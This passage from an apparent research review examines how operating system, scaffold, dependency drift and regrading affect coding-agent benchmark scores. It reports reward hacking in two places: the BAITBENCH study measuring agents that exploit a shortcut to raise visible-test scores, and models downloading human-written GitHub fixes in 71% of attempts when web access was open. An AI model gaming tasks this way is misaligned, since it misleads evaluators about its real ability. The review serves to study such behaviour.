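None of these studies isolates the effect of the operating system on a capable agent. That requires a crossed design, in which every model attempts the same tasks with the same scaffold on both Linux and Windows. Suitable tasks would involve fixing bugs in code shared by a project's Linux and Windows builds. The machines, package versions and limits should match, and each task's reference solution should pass repeatedly on both systems before any agent starts.

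The evaluator should also grade every patch on both systems, to separate the effect on the agent's work from the effect on the tests. Suppose a model gets these results:

| | Graded on Linux | Graded on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent worked on Linux | 60% | 54% |
| Agent worked on Windows | 55% | 50% |

An ordinary comparison would give 60% for Linux and 50% for Windows. The crossed results show that moving the agent to Windows lowers the score by 4 to 5 points, and moving the tests lowers it by 5 to 6. PowerShell also runs on Linux, so changing the shell separately would show how much of the drop from moving the agent comes from PowerShell.

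The number of tasks needed is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² · (σ_d² + 2v/k)

Here Δ is the effect to detect, σ_d is the standard deviation of the operating system's effect across tasks, v is the average variance of a single attempt at a task, and k is the number of attempts per task on each system. If σ_d is 0.3, v is 0.15 and k is 5, detecting a 6-point effect takes about 330 tasks, and detecting a 10-point effect takes about 120. OS-Bench has only 49 Windows tasks. Finding out whether the effect differs between models would also require testing several of them.

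The same design works for comparing processors, using matching Linux images for x86 and ARM without emulation. To compare macOS with Linux, an evaluator could run virtual machines of both on the same Mac, which would keep the processor constant.

### Using a Linux score to choose an agent for Windows

A Linux-only benchmark provides some evidence of how well an agent will perform on Windows, since finding and fixing a bug takes much the same skill on either system. In OS-Omni, the three best models on Linux were also the three best on Windows. But a Linux score is a poor guide to how much an agent's score will drop on Windows. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by 19 points on Linux and trailed it by 15 on Windows.

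A patch that passes its tests on Linux may not work on Windows, as many of the OS-Bench patches show. A customer who needs Windows software has to test it on Windows, even if the agent writes it on Linux. A Linux score is much more relevant to someone who runs the agent inside WSL 2 to write software for Linux servers, because the agent then works on Linux even though the computer runs Windows.

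## Experiments that change only the scaffold

On OS-Bench's Linux tasks, a different scaffold doubled Claude Sonnet 5's score. Other researchers have varied the scaffold while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Some found no measurable difference in scores, and others found gaps of more than 25 percentage points.

### How scaffolds affect results

Any part of a scaffold, from its tools to its stopping rule, can turn a success into a failure.

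Tool design affects whether a model finds out that something has gone wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by Kimi K3 at the same image-editing task, each with a different scaffold. Both times, the model started the image editor GIMP without the command that closes it, so GIMP waited indefinitely for input. The PI scaffold has no default time limit on commands, so GIMP kept running until the attempt ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. The openJiuwen scaffold stops a command after 300 seconds and reports a timeout. The model then worked out the cause, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed.

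Scaffolds also differ in the editing format they require. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 often left the new text out of its edit requests. OpenHands ends an attempt when an agent keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 attempts in the study, 48 of them because of Kimi's editing mistake, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. On one task, Kimi had designed a working solution but sent the same malformed request four times, so OpenHands ended the attempt before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed with PI and openJiuwen.

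Context trimming matters in long attempts, which can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the conversation automatically, but mini-SWE-agent does not, so its attempts end when they reach the limit. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the limit ended 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at hard SWE-bench Verified tasks with mini-SWE-agent, and at most one with the other two scaffolds. Most of the 11 were at tasks that the model also failed with the other scaffolds, so trimming would have made few of them succeed.

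A step limit can affect some models more than others. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) limited the scaffold Goose to 40 turns. MiniMax M2.5 failed 8 of 50 tasks by running out of turns, while Qwen 3.6 Plus failed only one that way.

Stopping rules determine what happens when a model stops too soon. If a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In Liu and Han's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode attempts ended with a reply cut off at this limit, and 33 failed. Small models also tend to signal that they have finished when required files are missing. Wang and Huang's scaffold, Mingbird, checks the files before it lets the model finish. Turning off five of its six completion checks lowered the average score by 15 points on 18 tasks with three attempts each (95% interval 6 to 25).

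### How large the differences are

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a comparison of three scaffolds, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The table lists this comparison with five others. The gap is the difference between a model's scores with two scaffolds.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per task | Largest gap (points) | Uncertainty |
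|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2 | Not stated | SWE-bench Verified | Not stated | 15 | Not stated |
| Liu and Han | 7 | 3 | 45 hard and 445 other SWE-bench Verified tasks | 1 to 3 | 14 | 90% interval 7 to 23 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | 1 | 8 | 95% interval 0 to 18 |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | 3 | 4 | 15 from τ-bench | 1 | 27 | p = 0.29 |
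| Starace | 5 | 3 | 139 from GAIA | 3 | 28 | 95% interval excludes 0 |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 282 from three benchmarks | 1 | 27 | Not measured |

#### SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, because in a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs were never more than 6 points apart.

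Liu and Han mostly found smaller differences on the same benchmark. They ran Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some runs unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

Four of the models also attempted the other 445 tasks, which allowed 12 comparisons between pairs of scaffolds. In eight of the 12, the 90% interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points. The four models ranked in the same order with all three scaffolds.

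Two models were notable exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other scaffolds on the larger set, probably in part because of the cut-off replies. Liu and Han reran the 73 tasks where replies had been cut off, twice with each reply limit. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit, which is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.076). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. The 14-point gap was the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so luck probably inflated it.

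Liu and Han also blocked internet access. In early runs without the block, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the human-written fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. In a test that allows web access, a scaffold with better web tools could score higher just by making such fixes easier to download.

#### Terminal-Bench Pro and τ-bench

In Vats and Golev's experiment, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks with Goose and 50% with both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% with Goose and 46% with each of the other two. Each task was worth 2 percentage points, and only MiniMax's 8-point gap came close to statistical significance.

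The τ-bench experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* was smaller still. GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 tasks with a scaffold that uses the model's built-in tool-calling format, but only 6 with ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning before each action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks with the tool-calling scaffold and 13 in an identical rerun, so a difference of 4 tasks is weak evidence on its own. As mentioned earlier, ReAct did worst with all three models. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because if the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last all three times in only about one case in 16.

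#### GAIA

Starace compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan first. In one, a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the steps and a rater reviews the work, with the same model in all three roles. In the other, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in points:

| Model | Level 1 questions | Level 2 questions (harder) | Level 2, counting provider errors as failures |
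|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns differ because a fault in Anthropic's web service broke many attempts, mostly with the planning scaffolds. Excluding those attempts, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. This assumes that the broken attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. Counting them as failures assumes that none would have succeeded, and gives a gap of 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two.

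The Opus gap also reflects a difference in tools, since ReAct had a web browser while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they organise the work. On Level 1, Haiku scored 23% when it had to write a complete plan first, clearly worse than with the planner, actor and rater. Organisation alone can therefore affect scores.

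#### A ranking that depends on the scaffold

Li and colleagues tested 66 configurations: five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, plus Claude and GPT in their own companies' scaffolds. These are the results for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 7.9 |
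| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |

Claude leads with OpenHands and trails with the other three scaffolds. Each score comes from one attempt per task, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. If results vary as much on these tasks as on SWE-bench, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so Claude's lead with OpenHands could easily be due to chance.

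Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the change in the gap between Claude and GPT. Switching from OpenHands to PI shifted the gap by 38 points in GPT's favour, more than four times the standard deviation expected from chance (about 8.5 points). The same switch also favoured GPT on the other two benchmarks, by 11.4 and 7.5 points. These results are strong evidence of a large interaction between model and scaffold, though there is only weak evidence that Claude is better than GPT with OpenHands.

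One likely reason is that PI gives a model very little help. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its PI commands, which protected it from the kind of hang that made Kimi K3 fail.

The companies' own scaffolds were not reliably the best for their models. Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 8 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT never scored highest with OpenAI's Codex. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

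#### A null result on cheating

Scaffolds might also affect how an agent behaves. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the task is meant to test. Its machine-learning tasks contain a shortcut that improves results on the visible test data but not on hidden data.

Prasad and colleagues first ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, then ran both in OpenCode. This gave 112 matched pairs of runs for GPT-5.4 and 97 for Sonnet. With each type of task weighted equally, GPT-5.4 cheated 4.7 points more often in OpenCode and Sonnet 4.2 points less often. Neither change was statistically significant. They estimate at least a 99% probability that each effect is smaller than 15 points, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

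Sonnet cheated about 20 points more often than GPT-5.4 when each used its own company's scaffold, but only 9 points more often when both used OpenCode. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the scaffolds, although the paper concludes that scaffolds do not explain the differences between models. The experiment measured willingness to cheat, so it is not evidence about whether scaffolds change capability scores.

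### Differences in cost

Two scaffolds with similar scores can use very different amounts of computing. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000.

The real difference is probably much smaller, because the scaffolds appear to count tokens differently. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, but a scaffold normally sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation so far on every turn, which takes far more tokens. OpenCode's figure works out to about 26,000 tokens per turn, which is plausible. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose reported, whereas the totals for the other scaffolds explicitly include text that the provider had stored from earlier turns. They acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute to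 the gap.

Liu and Han calculated costs more consistently, applying one price list to every scaffold's tokens. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode but did not score detectably higher. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the most expensive scaffold cost 3% more than the cheapest.

The difference in token use between scaffolds varies because total use depends on both the length of each step and the number of steps. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps with mini-SWE-agent and 104 with Claude Code, and it used more tokens in total with mini-SWE-agent.

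Spending more does not reliably raise the score either. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% with PI at $4.66 per task and 52% with DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. If an evaluator set a spending limit of $10 per task, it would cut short many of the attempts with DeepSeek Harness but leave most of those with PI unaffected, so the difference in cost would affect the scores.

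### Why the results vary so much

Small samples explain some of the largest and smallest gaps. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks and one attempt at each would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, so a null result from a test of that size is weak evidence that there is no difference. Small samples can also exaggerate effects, especially when researchers report the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds. If four scaffolds were equally good, one attempt at each of 63 tasks would still typically produce a gap of about 9 points. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, the 11-point gaps for GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 are not much larger than that. Only the gaps for Claude (27 points) and Kimi (17 points) are clearly larger.

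The size of the gap also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Liu and Han compared three finished products that developers had refined on coding tasks. Gaps tend to be larger when one scaffold is minimal or badly matched to the test. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another, while ordinary models varied much less.

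Model settings can also create a mismatch with the scaffold. Turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it with Claude Code and OpenCode. Starace turned off reasoning for every model to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have helped partly by replacing planning that the models would have done themselves with reasoning on.

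Budgets can enlarge or remove a score gap between scaffolds. Codex's advantage over Terminus-2, described earlier, mostly disappeared with longer time limits. More time would not have helped Kimi with the GIMP task, because PI would have left the command hanging regardless of the limit.

Researchers also differ in how they treat faults in the testing system. On Terminal-Bench 4, errors from the model provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 attempts with PI. Li and colleagues counted these as failures because they consider recovering from such errors to be part of the scaffold's job. This rule is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but it makes PI's score depend partly on the provider's reliability during the tests.

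### Do scaffolds matter less for stronger models?

Epoch AI thinks scaffolds matter more for weaker models, and Li and colleagues say that *Harness-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern. This is plausible because a stronger model should be better at planning, noticing errors and working around awkward tools.

Very small models that stop early can benefit from a scaffold that makes them continue. Wang and Huang tested a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on 18 tasks, with one attempt per task and scaffold. It scored 82% with Mingbird and 27% with the best of three other scaffolds. Of the 54 attempts with the other scaffolds, 53 stopped within two minutes, although the model had at least 90 minutes. Wang and Huang designed both Mingbird and the tasks, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

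The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are less sensitive to the scaffold. Starace predicted in advance that the leading models would be. Within the Claude family, this was true on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all. Scaffold effects differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction.

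*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, also contradicts the prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% with Claude Code and 70% with Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores with four scaffolds differed by at most 1 point. Codex is a competing company's product, so Claude's 22-point gap may reflect a poor match with Codex more than the strength of the model.

Liu and Han's results fit the prediction better. On the larger set of SWE-bench tasks, changing the scaffold shifted the score by about 2 points for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, and by 5 to 9 points for the two Qwen models. But Opus solved more than 93% of these tasks with every scaffold, so its scores could not have differed much.

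Very low scores can hide scaffold effects in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores ranged from 3% to 10%, a gap of 6 points, while Claude Opus 5's ranged from 30% to 57%, a gap of 27. On the log-odds scale described earlier, the two gaps are almost equal, at 1.2 and 1.1, though DeepSeek's is very uncertain because it is a difference of only four tasks. Comparing gaps in percentage points can therefore make models in the middle of the range look more sensitive to the scaffold than those near either end.

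How a scaffold affects a model's score may depend more on the model's particular weaknesses than on its overall strength. Kimi K3 did best with openJiuwen on all three of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points, and openJiuwen's separate writing and editing tools avoided Kimi K3's most damaging mistake. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested individual scaffold components with four models and found that their effects also depended on the model. Explicit planning raised success rates for weaker models but slightly lowered them for stronger ones, while saving money. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at using a command line, but models that were good at it did better without them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that scaffold effects will disappear as models improve.

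### Does the scaffold matter more than the environment?

Epoch AI considers the environment's effect "moderate compared to the scaffold". It says the environment usually has little influence unless it is broken or lets agents cheat.

Results on SWE-bench support this. Giving containers five times the baseline memory raised Anthropic's score by only 1.5 points, while Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 and 15 points. The typical scaffold difference on SWE-bench may still be small, since most of Liu and Han's comparisons rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

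The ranking is less certain on Terminal-Bench, where tasks need more memory and time. When Gupta and colleagues removed the limits on both, scores rose by 5.6 points on average and by 11.9 points for one model, which is about as large as many of the scaffold differences. The largest scaffold effects, such as Claude's 27 points, are bigger than any effect of memory or time limits in these experiments. But Li and colleagues compared scaffolds with very different designs, while Gupta and colleagues changed only two features of the environment. A change of operating system might matter more, although no experiment has isolated its effect on a capable agent.

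The two effects also depend on each other, since the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 shrinks under longer time limits. Epoch AI's ranking is a reasonable guide to what to test first on a benchmark like SWE-bench, but it doesn't justify leaving the environment uncontrolled, particularly when comparing scores that are only a few points apart.

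## Re-executed evaluations and changing dependency versions

An evaluator who reruns a test a year later with the same scaffold, machine and limits can still get a different score, because the packages that tasks install keep changing. Dependency drift is a change in these packages that breaks a task or alters its difficulty.

### How a new release changes a task

Suppose a designer writes a task in March that asks an agent to fix a script that totals sales figures. The recipe for the container image installs a data-analysis package without naming a version, so it gets the newest release, 1.9. In September the package's developers release version 2.0, which removes an old function for reading spreadsheets. Anyone who builds the image after that gets 2.0.

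If another package in the recipe requires a version below 2.0, the build fails. This does little harm, because the evaluator notices that the task never starts. If the build succeeds, the script may crash on the missing function before it reaches the faulty sum. The agent then has to rewrite the file-reading code before it can start on the real problem, so the task is harder than it was in March. Or the verifier itself may call the missing function, in which case an agent that does everything right still fails, and the results show this the same way as a wrong answer.

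Drift can also raise scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that a broken build in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 task overfull-hbox had left the verifier without a correct answer to compare with, so it accepted output it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with fixed images, but its tasks still changed over time because they have internet access. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), external dependencies had changed in nine of the 89 tasks by May 2026. Buchanan and colleagues later put the number at 12.

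### Repairs to Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench

The company Poolside ran into these problems while testing its own coding models, and an appendix to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* lists its repairs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Poolside updated nine tasks whose dependencies had drifted. For another seven, it copied all the external packages and files to its own storage, mainly because outside servers limit how often one user can download from them. These are its main repairs to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with other programming languages:

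| Task | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| astropy-8872 | Version 68.0.0 of the setuptools package prints a warning that makes grading fail | Install version 58.0.0 |
| astropy-7606 | A test's name in the output differs from its name in the benchmark's list | Correct the mismatch |
| sphinx-8475 | The tests request a page from w3.org, which refuses | Tolerate the refusal |
| django-10097 | A database error during clean-up fails even the reference solution | Ignore that error if it is the only one |
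| Eight tasks from Requests | The tests use the website httpbin.org, which can return errors under heavy load | Run a local substitute |
| tokio-4384 (Multilingual) | Package versions do not match | Pin three packages |
| tokio-6838 (Multilingual) | The core of the operating system on Poolside's machines reports a closed connection differently | Accept either report |

Only some of these problems are drift. An overloaded website makes tests flaky, and the second Tokio fault came from the host machine, which no stored image includes. Pinning also works only if the pinned version is the right one. The image for astropy-8872 already specified a setuptools version, 68.0.0, but it was the wrong one.

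The repairs to SWE-bench Verified affect 12 of its 500 tasks, so they could change a score by at most 2.4 percentage points. The real change is probably smaller, because some agents would fail these tasks anyway and httpbin.org works most of the time.

#### Two lists of drifted tasks

Poolside lists nine Terminal-Bench tasks that drifted, and Buchanan and colleagues list 12, but only four tasks are on both lists. The lists differ partly because the teams classified problems differently. Both teams repaired crack-7z-hash, for example, but Buchanan and colleagues attributed its problems to time and memory limits rather than drift. The drift a team finds also depends on when it checks the tasks and which servers its machines can reach.

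Drift is hard to recognise by reading a task. Buchanan and colleagues had several cheaper language models look for faults and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.6 for unfair tests and for inadequate resources, but only 0.21 to 0.41 for drift. They therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution, which should still pass. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the published solutions to several benchmarks no longer passed those benchmarks' tests, usually because the environment had drifted. Rerunning the reference solution can miss a fault like the one in overfull-hbox, because a verifier that accepts too much will normally accept the reference solution as well.

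#### The effect on scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the repairs, so their data give a rough idea of how much drift affects pass rates. On the eight of their 12 drifted tasks that had no other fault, the average pass rate fell by about 5 points after repair, and only one task's pass rate rose. The other four tasks also had instructions that did not match their tests, and their average pass rate rose by 17 points.

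Repairing the eight tasks therefore lowered the average score on the whole benchmark by about 0.4 points. Most of that drop may be due to chance, because pass rates moved by up to 7 points even on the four tasks where Buchanan and colleagues changed only the reference solution, which agents never see. Drift had caused many of the eight tasks to fail the maintainers' checks without making them much harder for agents, which can choose another package or method when one fails.

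### Images built on different days

SWE-bench originally required evaluators to build the images themselves from supplied instructions. Epoch AI found that these instructions generally do not pin package versions. Those for a typical Django problem specify version 3.3.2 or later of the asgiref package, so the installed version depends on when the image is built. Epoch AI still built 2,290 of the 2,294 images, including all 500 for SWE-bench Verified, and published them so that others could download the same copies.

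Old package versions can also stop images from building. While making the images smaller, Epoch AI's engineer changed a setting of pip, Python's package installer, and some images then failed to build. The engineer spent a day finding the cause. Images for the oldest problems contain old versions of Python, which come with old versions of pip, and pip versions before 19 crash on the setting's new value, which later versions accept.

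According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs its tests with the dependencies of one fixed SWE-bench release and no network access. It blocks the network to prevent cheating, and this also stops packages from changing during an attempt.

Designers who have to build an environment for old code can also use the "time-machine" described in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025). It sits between the installer and the package server and offers only versions released before the task's date. In the sales example, a designer could build the March environment in September and still get version 1.9. The method depends on the server keeping its old releases.

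#### Flaky tests in SWE-bench Lite

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of these issues. The researchers gave a model 250 attempts at each of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. When they graded the same patches repeatedly, tests for 34 problems sometimes passed and sometimes failed. For 30 of these problems, even the reference solution gave inconsistent results. Django accounted for 25 of the 34.

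Flaky tests are especially damaging when one success among many attempts counts as solving the problem. If a flaky test wrongly accepts a bad patch 1% of the time, a model that submits 250 bad patches has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. Brown and colleagues therefore ran the flaky tests 11 times per patch and took the majority result. Removing the 34 problems with flaky tests did not change their main finding that the share of problems solved keeps rising with more attempts.

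Another problem, astropy-6938, was flaky on some machines but not on others. SWE-bench's developers could reproduce the flakiness, but Brown and colleagues could not. Their preliminary explanation was unpinned packages in the images. If so, the results may have differed only because the machines' owners built the images at different times, not because of the hardware.

### Online and offline grading

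Drift can affect grading even if the image never changes, because some verifiers grade online, meaning they download packages before they run the tests. An evaluator can avoid this drift by grading offline, with the verifier disconnected from the network, which also protects the result from server outages. However, a correct patch may then fail because it needs a package that the image lacks.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks in several languages. They took patches the benchmark had officially accepted and graded each one three times in each of three conditions: simulated online grading, the benchmark's offline option, and offline grading with the patch's own packages added. They counted a patch as wrongly rejected if it passed every time in the first and third conditions,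 failed every time in the second, and left a network error in the log.

The researchers preregistered the code, the sample and a decision rule. The hypothesis would stand only if offline grading wrongly rejected at least 3% of patches, on at least five tasks, with a lower confidence bound above 1%. They also predicted that the hypothesis would fail. Preregistration prevents researchers from changing the threshold after seeing the results, but it doesn't make a small sample more informative.

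#### No rejections among 59 patches

Offline grading rejected none of the 281 patches that Ding and colleagues could evaluate. But the three conditions were identical for the 222 patches in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, because the simulation supplied extra packages only for Go. Only the 59 Go patches, from 25 tasks, tested offline grading.

If offline grading wrongly rejects a share p of such patches, the chance of seeing no rejections among n independent patches is:

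(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper confidence limit is the rejection rate p at which the chance of finding no rejections falls to 5%. For 59 patches, it is 4.95%. If the true rate were 3%, a study of this size would find no rejections about 17% of the time, so the result does not rule out that rate, which Ding and colleagues had set out to detect. Ruling it out would take 99 independent patches without a rejection.

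The patches are not fully independent, because several of them solve the same task. When tasks are counted instead of patches, the upper limit on the share with a wrong rejection is 11.3%. If the 13 Go patches that Ding and colleagues could not evaluate were all wrong rejections, the upper limit for patches would be 27%.

The decision rule was also less demanding than it looks, because it applied to all 281 patches although only the Go patches could fail. Ignoring the study's sampling weights, offline grading would have had to reject about 14% of the Go patches to reach 3% overall. Ding and colleagues say the negative result does not assure that offline grading is safe.

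They also counted rejections only on tasks where the reference solution passes offline. This excluded one Go task in the sample, because its reference solution could not download what it needed. Any other correct patch that needs the same download would also fail offline, but the rejection rate does not include failures on such tasks.

A follow-up on the remaining 63 Go tasks was inconclusive. Two patches each failed one offline run, but the reference solution to one of those tasks crashed in the same way during simulated online grading. The crashes may be ordinary flakiness.

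#### A cache built from the reference solution

Some evaluators grade offline but first store the packages that the reference solution needs. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a cache for 11 Go tasks, chosen because each reference solution changes a package version. All 11 reference solutions passed, but six of 15 other accepted patches failed because of the cache. All six passed again once they added the packages those patches needed.

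On one task, patches from three models solved the problem differently from the reference solution, using a package for comparing version numbers. They failed with the cache because it lacked the versions they needed. When their packages were available, the patches passed the same tests as the reference solution.

Ding and colleagues looked where they expected problems, so six out of 15 does not estimate how often this happens. On five similar tasks from their other samples, the cache rejected nothing. The six cases still show that checking the reference solution is not enough to validate an offline verifier. An evaluator should also try correct solutions that use other packages.

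Ding and colleagues tested version 1 of SWE-bench Pro. Version 2, which the maintainers released in September 2026, still uses online grading, and the reference solutions to all 642 of its tasks pass.

### Re-running an archive of evaluations

In a second preregistered study, Ding and colleagues tested whether a complete rerun of the tests would reproduce old results. They used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses SWE-bench Verified scores to compare the resulting versions. The archive also covers two variants of the system, one without self-improvement and one without open-ended exploration.

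Ding and colleagues regraded 1,929 archived patches six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. The quarter-processor runs simulate processor contention, in which many containers compete for the same machine. Slow processing can cause failures in flaky tests like those described earlier.

A sixteenfold cut in processing power had almost no effect on grading, at least for these tests, which come from only three Python projects. No run timed out, and only two of the 1,929 patches gave mixed results with four processors. Those two, both from one task, were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed under contention.

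The best agent version and the ranking of the three systems also stayed the same, but the original margins were wide. The best version had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favor to reverse their order. The study provides little evidence about whether the order would hold for two agents that are one or two tasks apart.

#### Where old and new verdicts differed

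For 23 patches (1.2%), all six reruns contradicted the archived verdict. Seven of these were on astropy-7606, where the benchmark's maintainers had since removed a test from the required list. Nine were on two tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which was impossible in the offline reruns.

The last seven were on django-10097, the task with the database error in Poolside's list. All seven patches had failed in the archive but passed in all 42 reruns. When one of the researchers repeated the whole experiment on a second computer, the patches failed in all 42, with database errors like those in the archive. The patches and the recorded versions of the project's code were the same on both machines. In these reruns, the verdict depended entirely on which computer ran the tests, and Ding and colleagues did not find the cause.

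Across all the reruns, the two computers gave the same result 99.5% of the time. The result of a single task can therefore depend completely on the machine while the total score barely changes.

#### Rebuilt images

SWE-bench's maintainers replaced the images for all 200 tasks in the archive in August 2026, under the same "latest" label. An evaluator who downloads the official images by that label can now get different files than one who downloaded them in July. Ding and colleagues regraded the 1,929 patches with a snapshot of rebuilt images from October, and the majority verdict changed for 16 of them (0.83%).

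Half of the changes were in eight patches for Astropy, which failed every time with the old images and passed every time with the new ones. The new images contain a different version of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether this was the cause. The other changes involved tests that are unstable or depend on timing. Neither the best agent version nor the ranking changed.

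This is strong evidence that rebuilding SWE-bench images has only a small effect on grading. Even if the 0.83% of verdicts that changed had all gone in the same direction, the average score would have moved by 0.83 points, less than the typical variation between two runs of the same agent. Rebuilt images rarely match the originals exactly, as the Docker study described earlier found, but a new dependency version can change a verdict only if the tests use something that changed in it.

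Newer grading software can have a larger effect. When Ding and colleagues gave the 6,006 archived logs to SWE-bench 5.0.2, it could not use any of them because they lacked two marker lines that the new version requires. After the team added the lines, every verdict matched.

### What regrading misses

Regrading finished patches shows how the environment affects grading but not how it affects an agent's work. In the sales example, an agent that runs out of time while replacing the missing function leaves no correct patch, so a researcher who later regrades accepted patches will miss that attempt. Ding and colleagues' first study has this limitation by design, since it started from patches that had already passed.

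The archive study has a related limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results to choose which versions to develop further, so a few different verdicts early on could have led it to develop another version and produce different agents. Ding and colleagues could not observe this because they kept the history fixed.

Measuring the effect on agents requires running them again. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the repaired version 2.1. The rankings were very similar (correlation 0.958), but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by three places. Most of these changes were not due to drift, because the repairs also corrected tests, instructions and resource limits.

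Buchanan and colleagues also cite a result from Z.ai that is more specific to the environment. Z.ai adjusted the images for all 89 tasks to work with the Claude Code scaffold. One fix installed procps, a standard set of system tools whose absence had crashed the agent. The environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. This gain is for one model, and run-to-run variation could account for part of it, but it is much larger than the 0.83% of verdicts that changed with rebuilt SWE-bench images. Regrading could not have revealed the gain, because an agent that crashes has no finished solution to regrade.

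A direct test of drift would run the same agents many times in both a task's original image and a newly built one, with the instructions and tests unchanged. Neither Buchanan and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues ran such a test.

### Tasks that were faulty from the start

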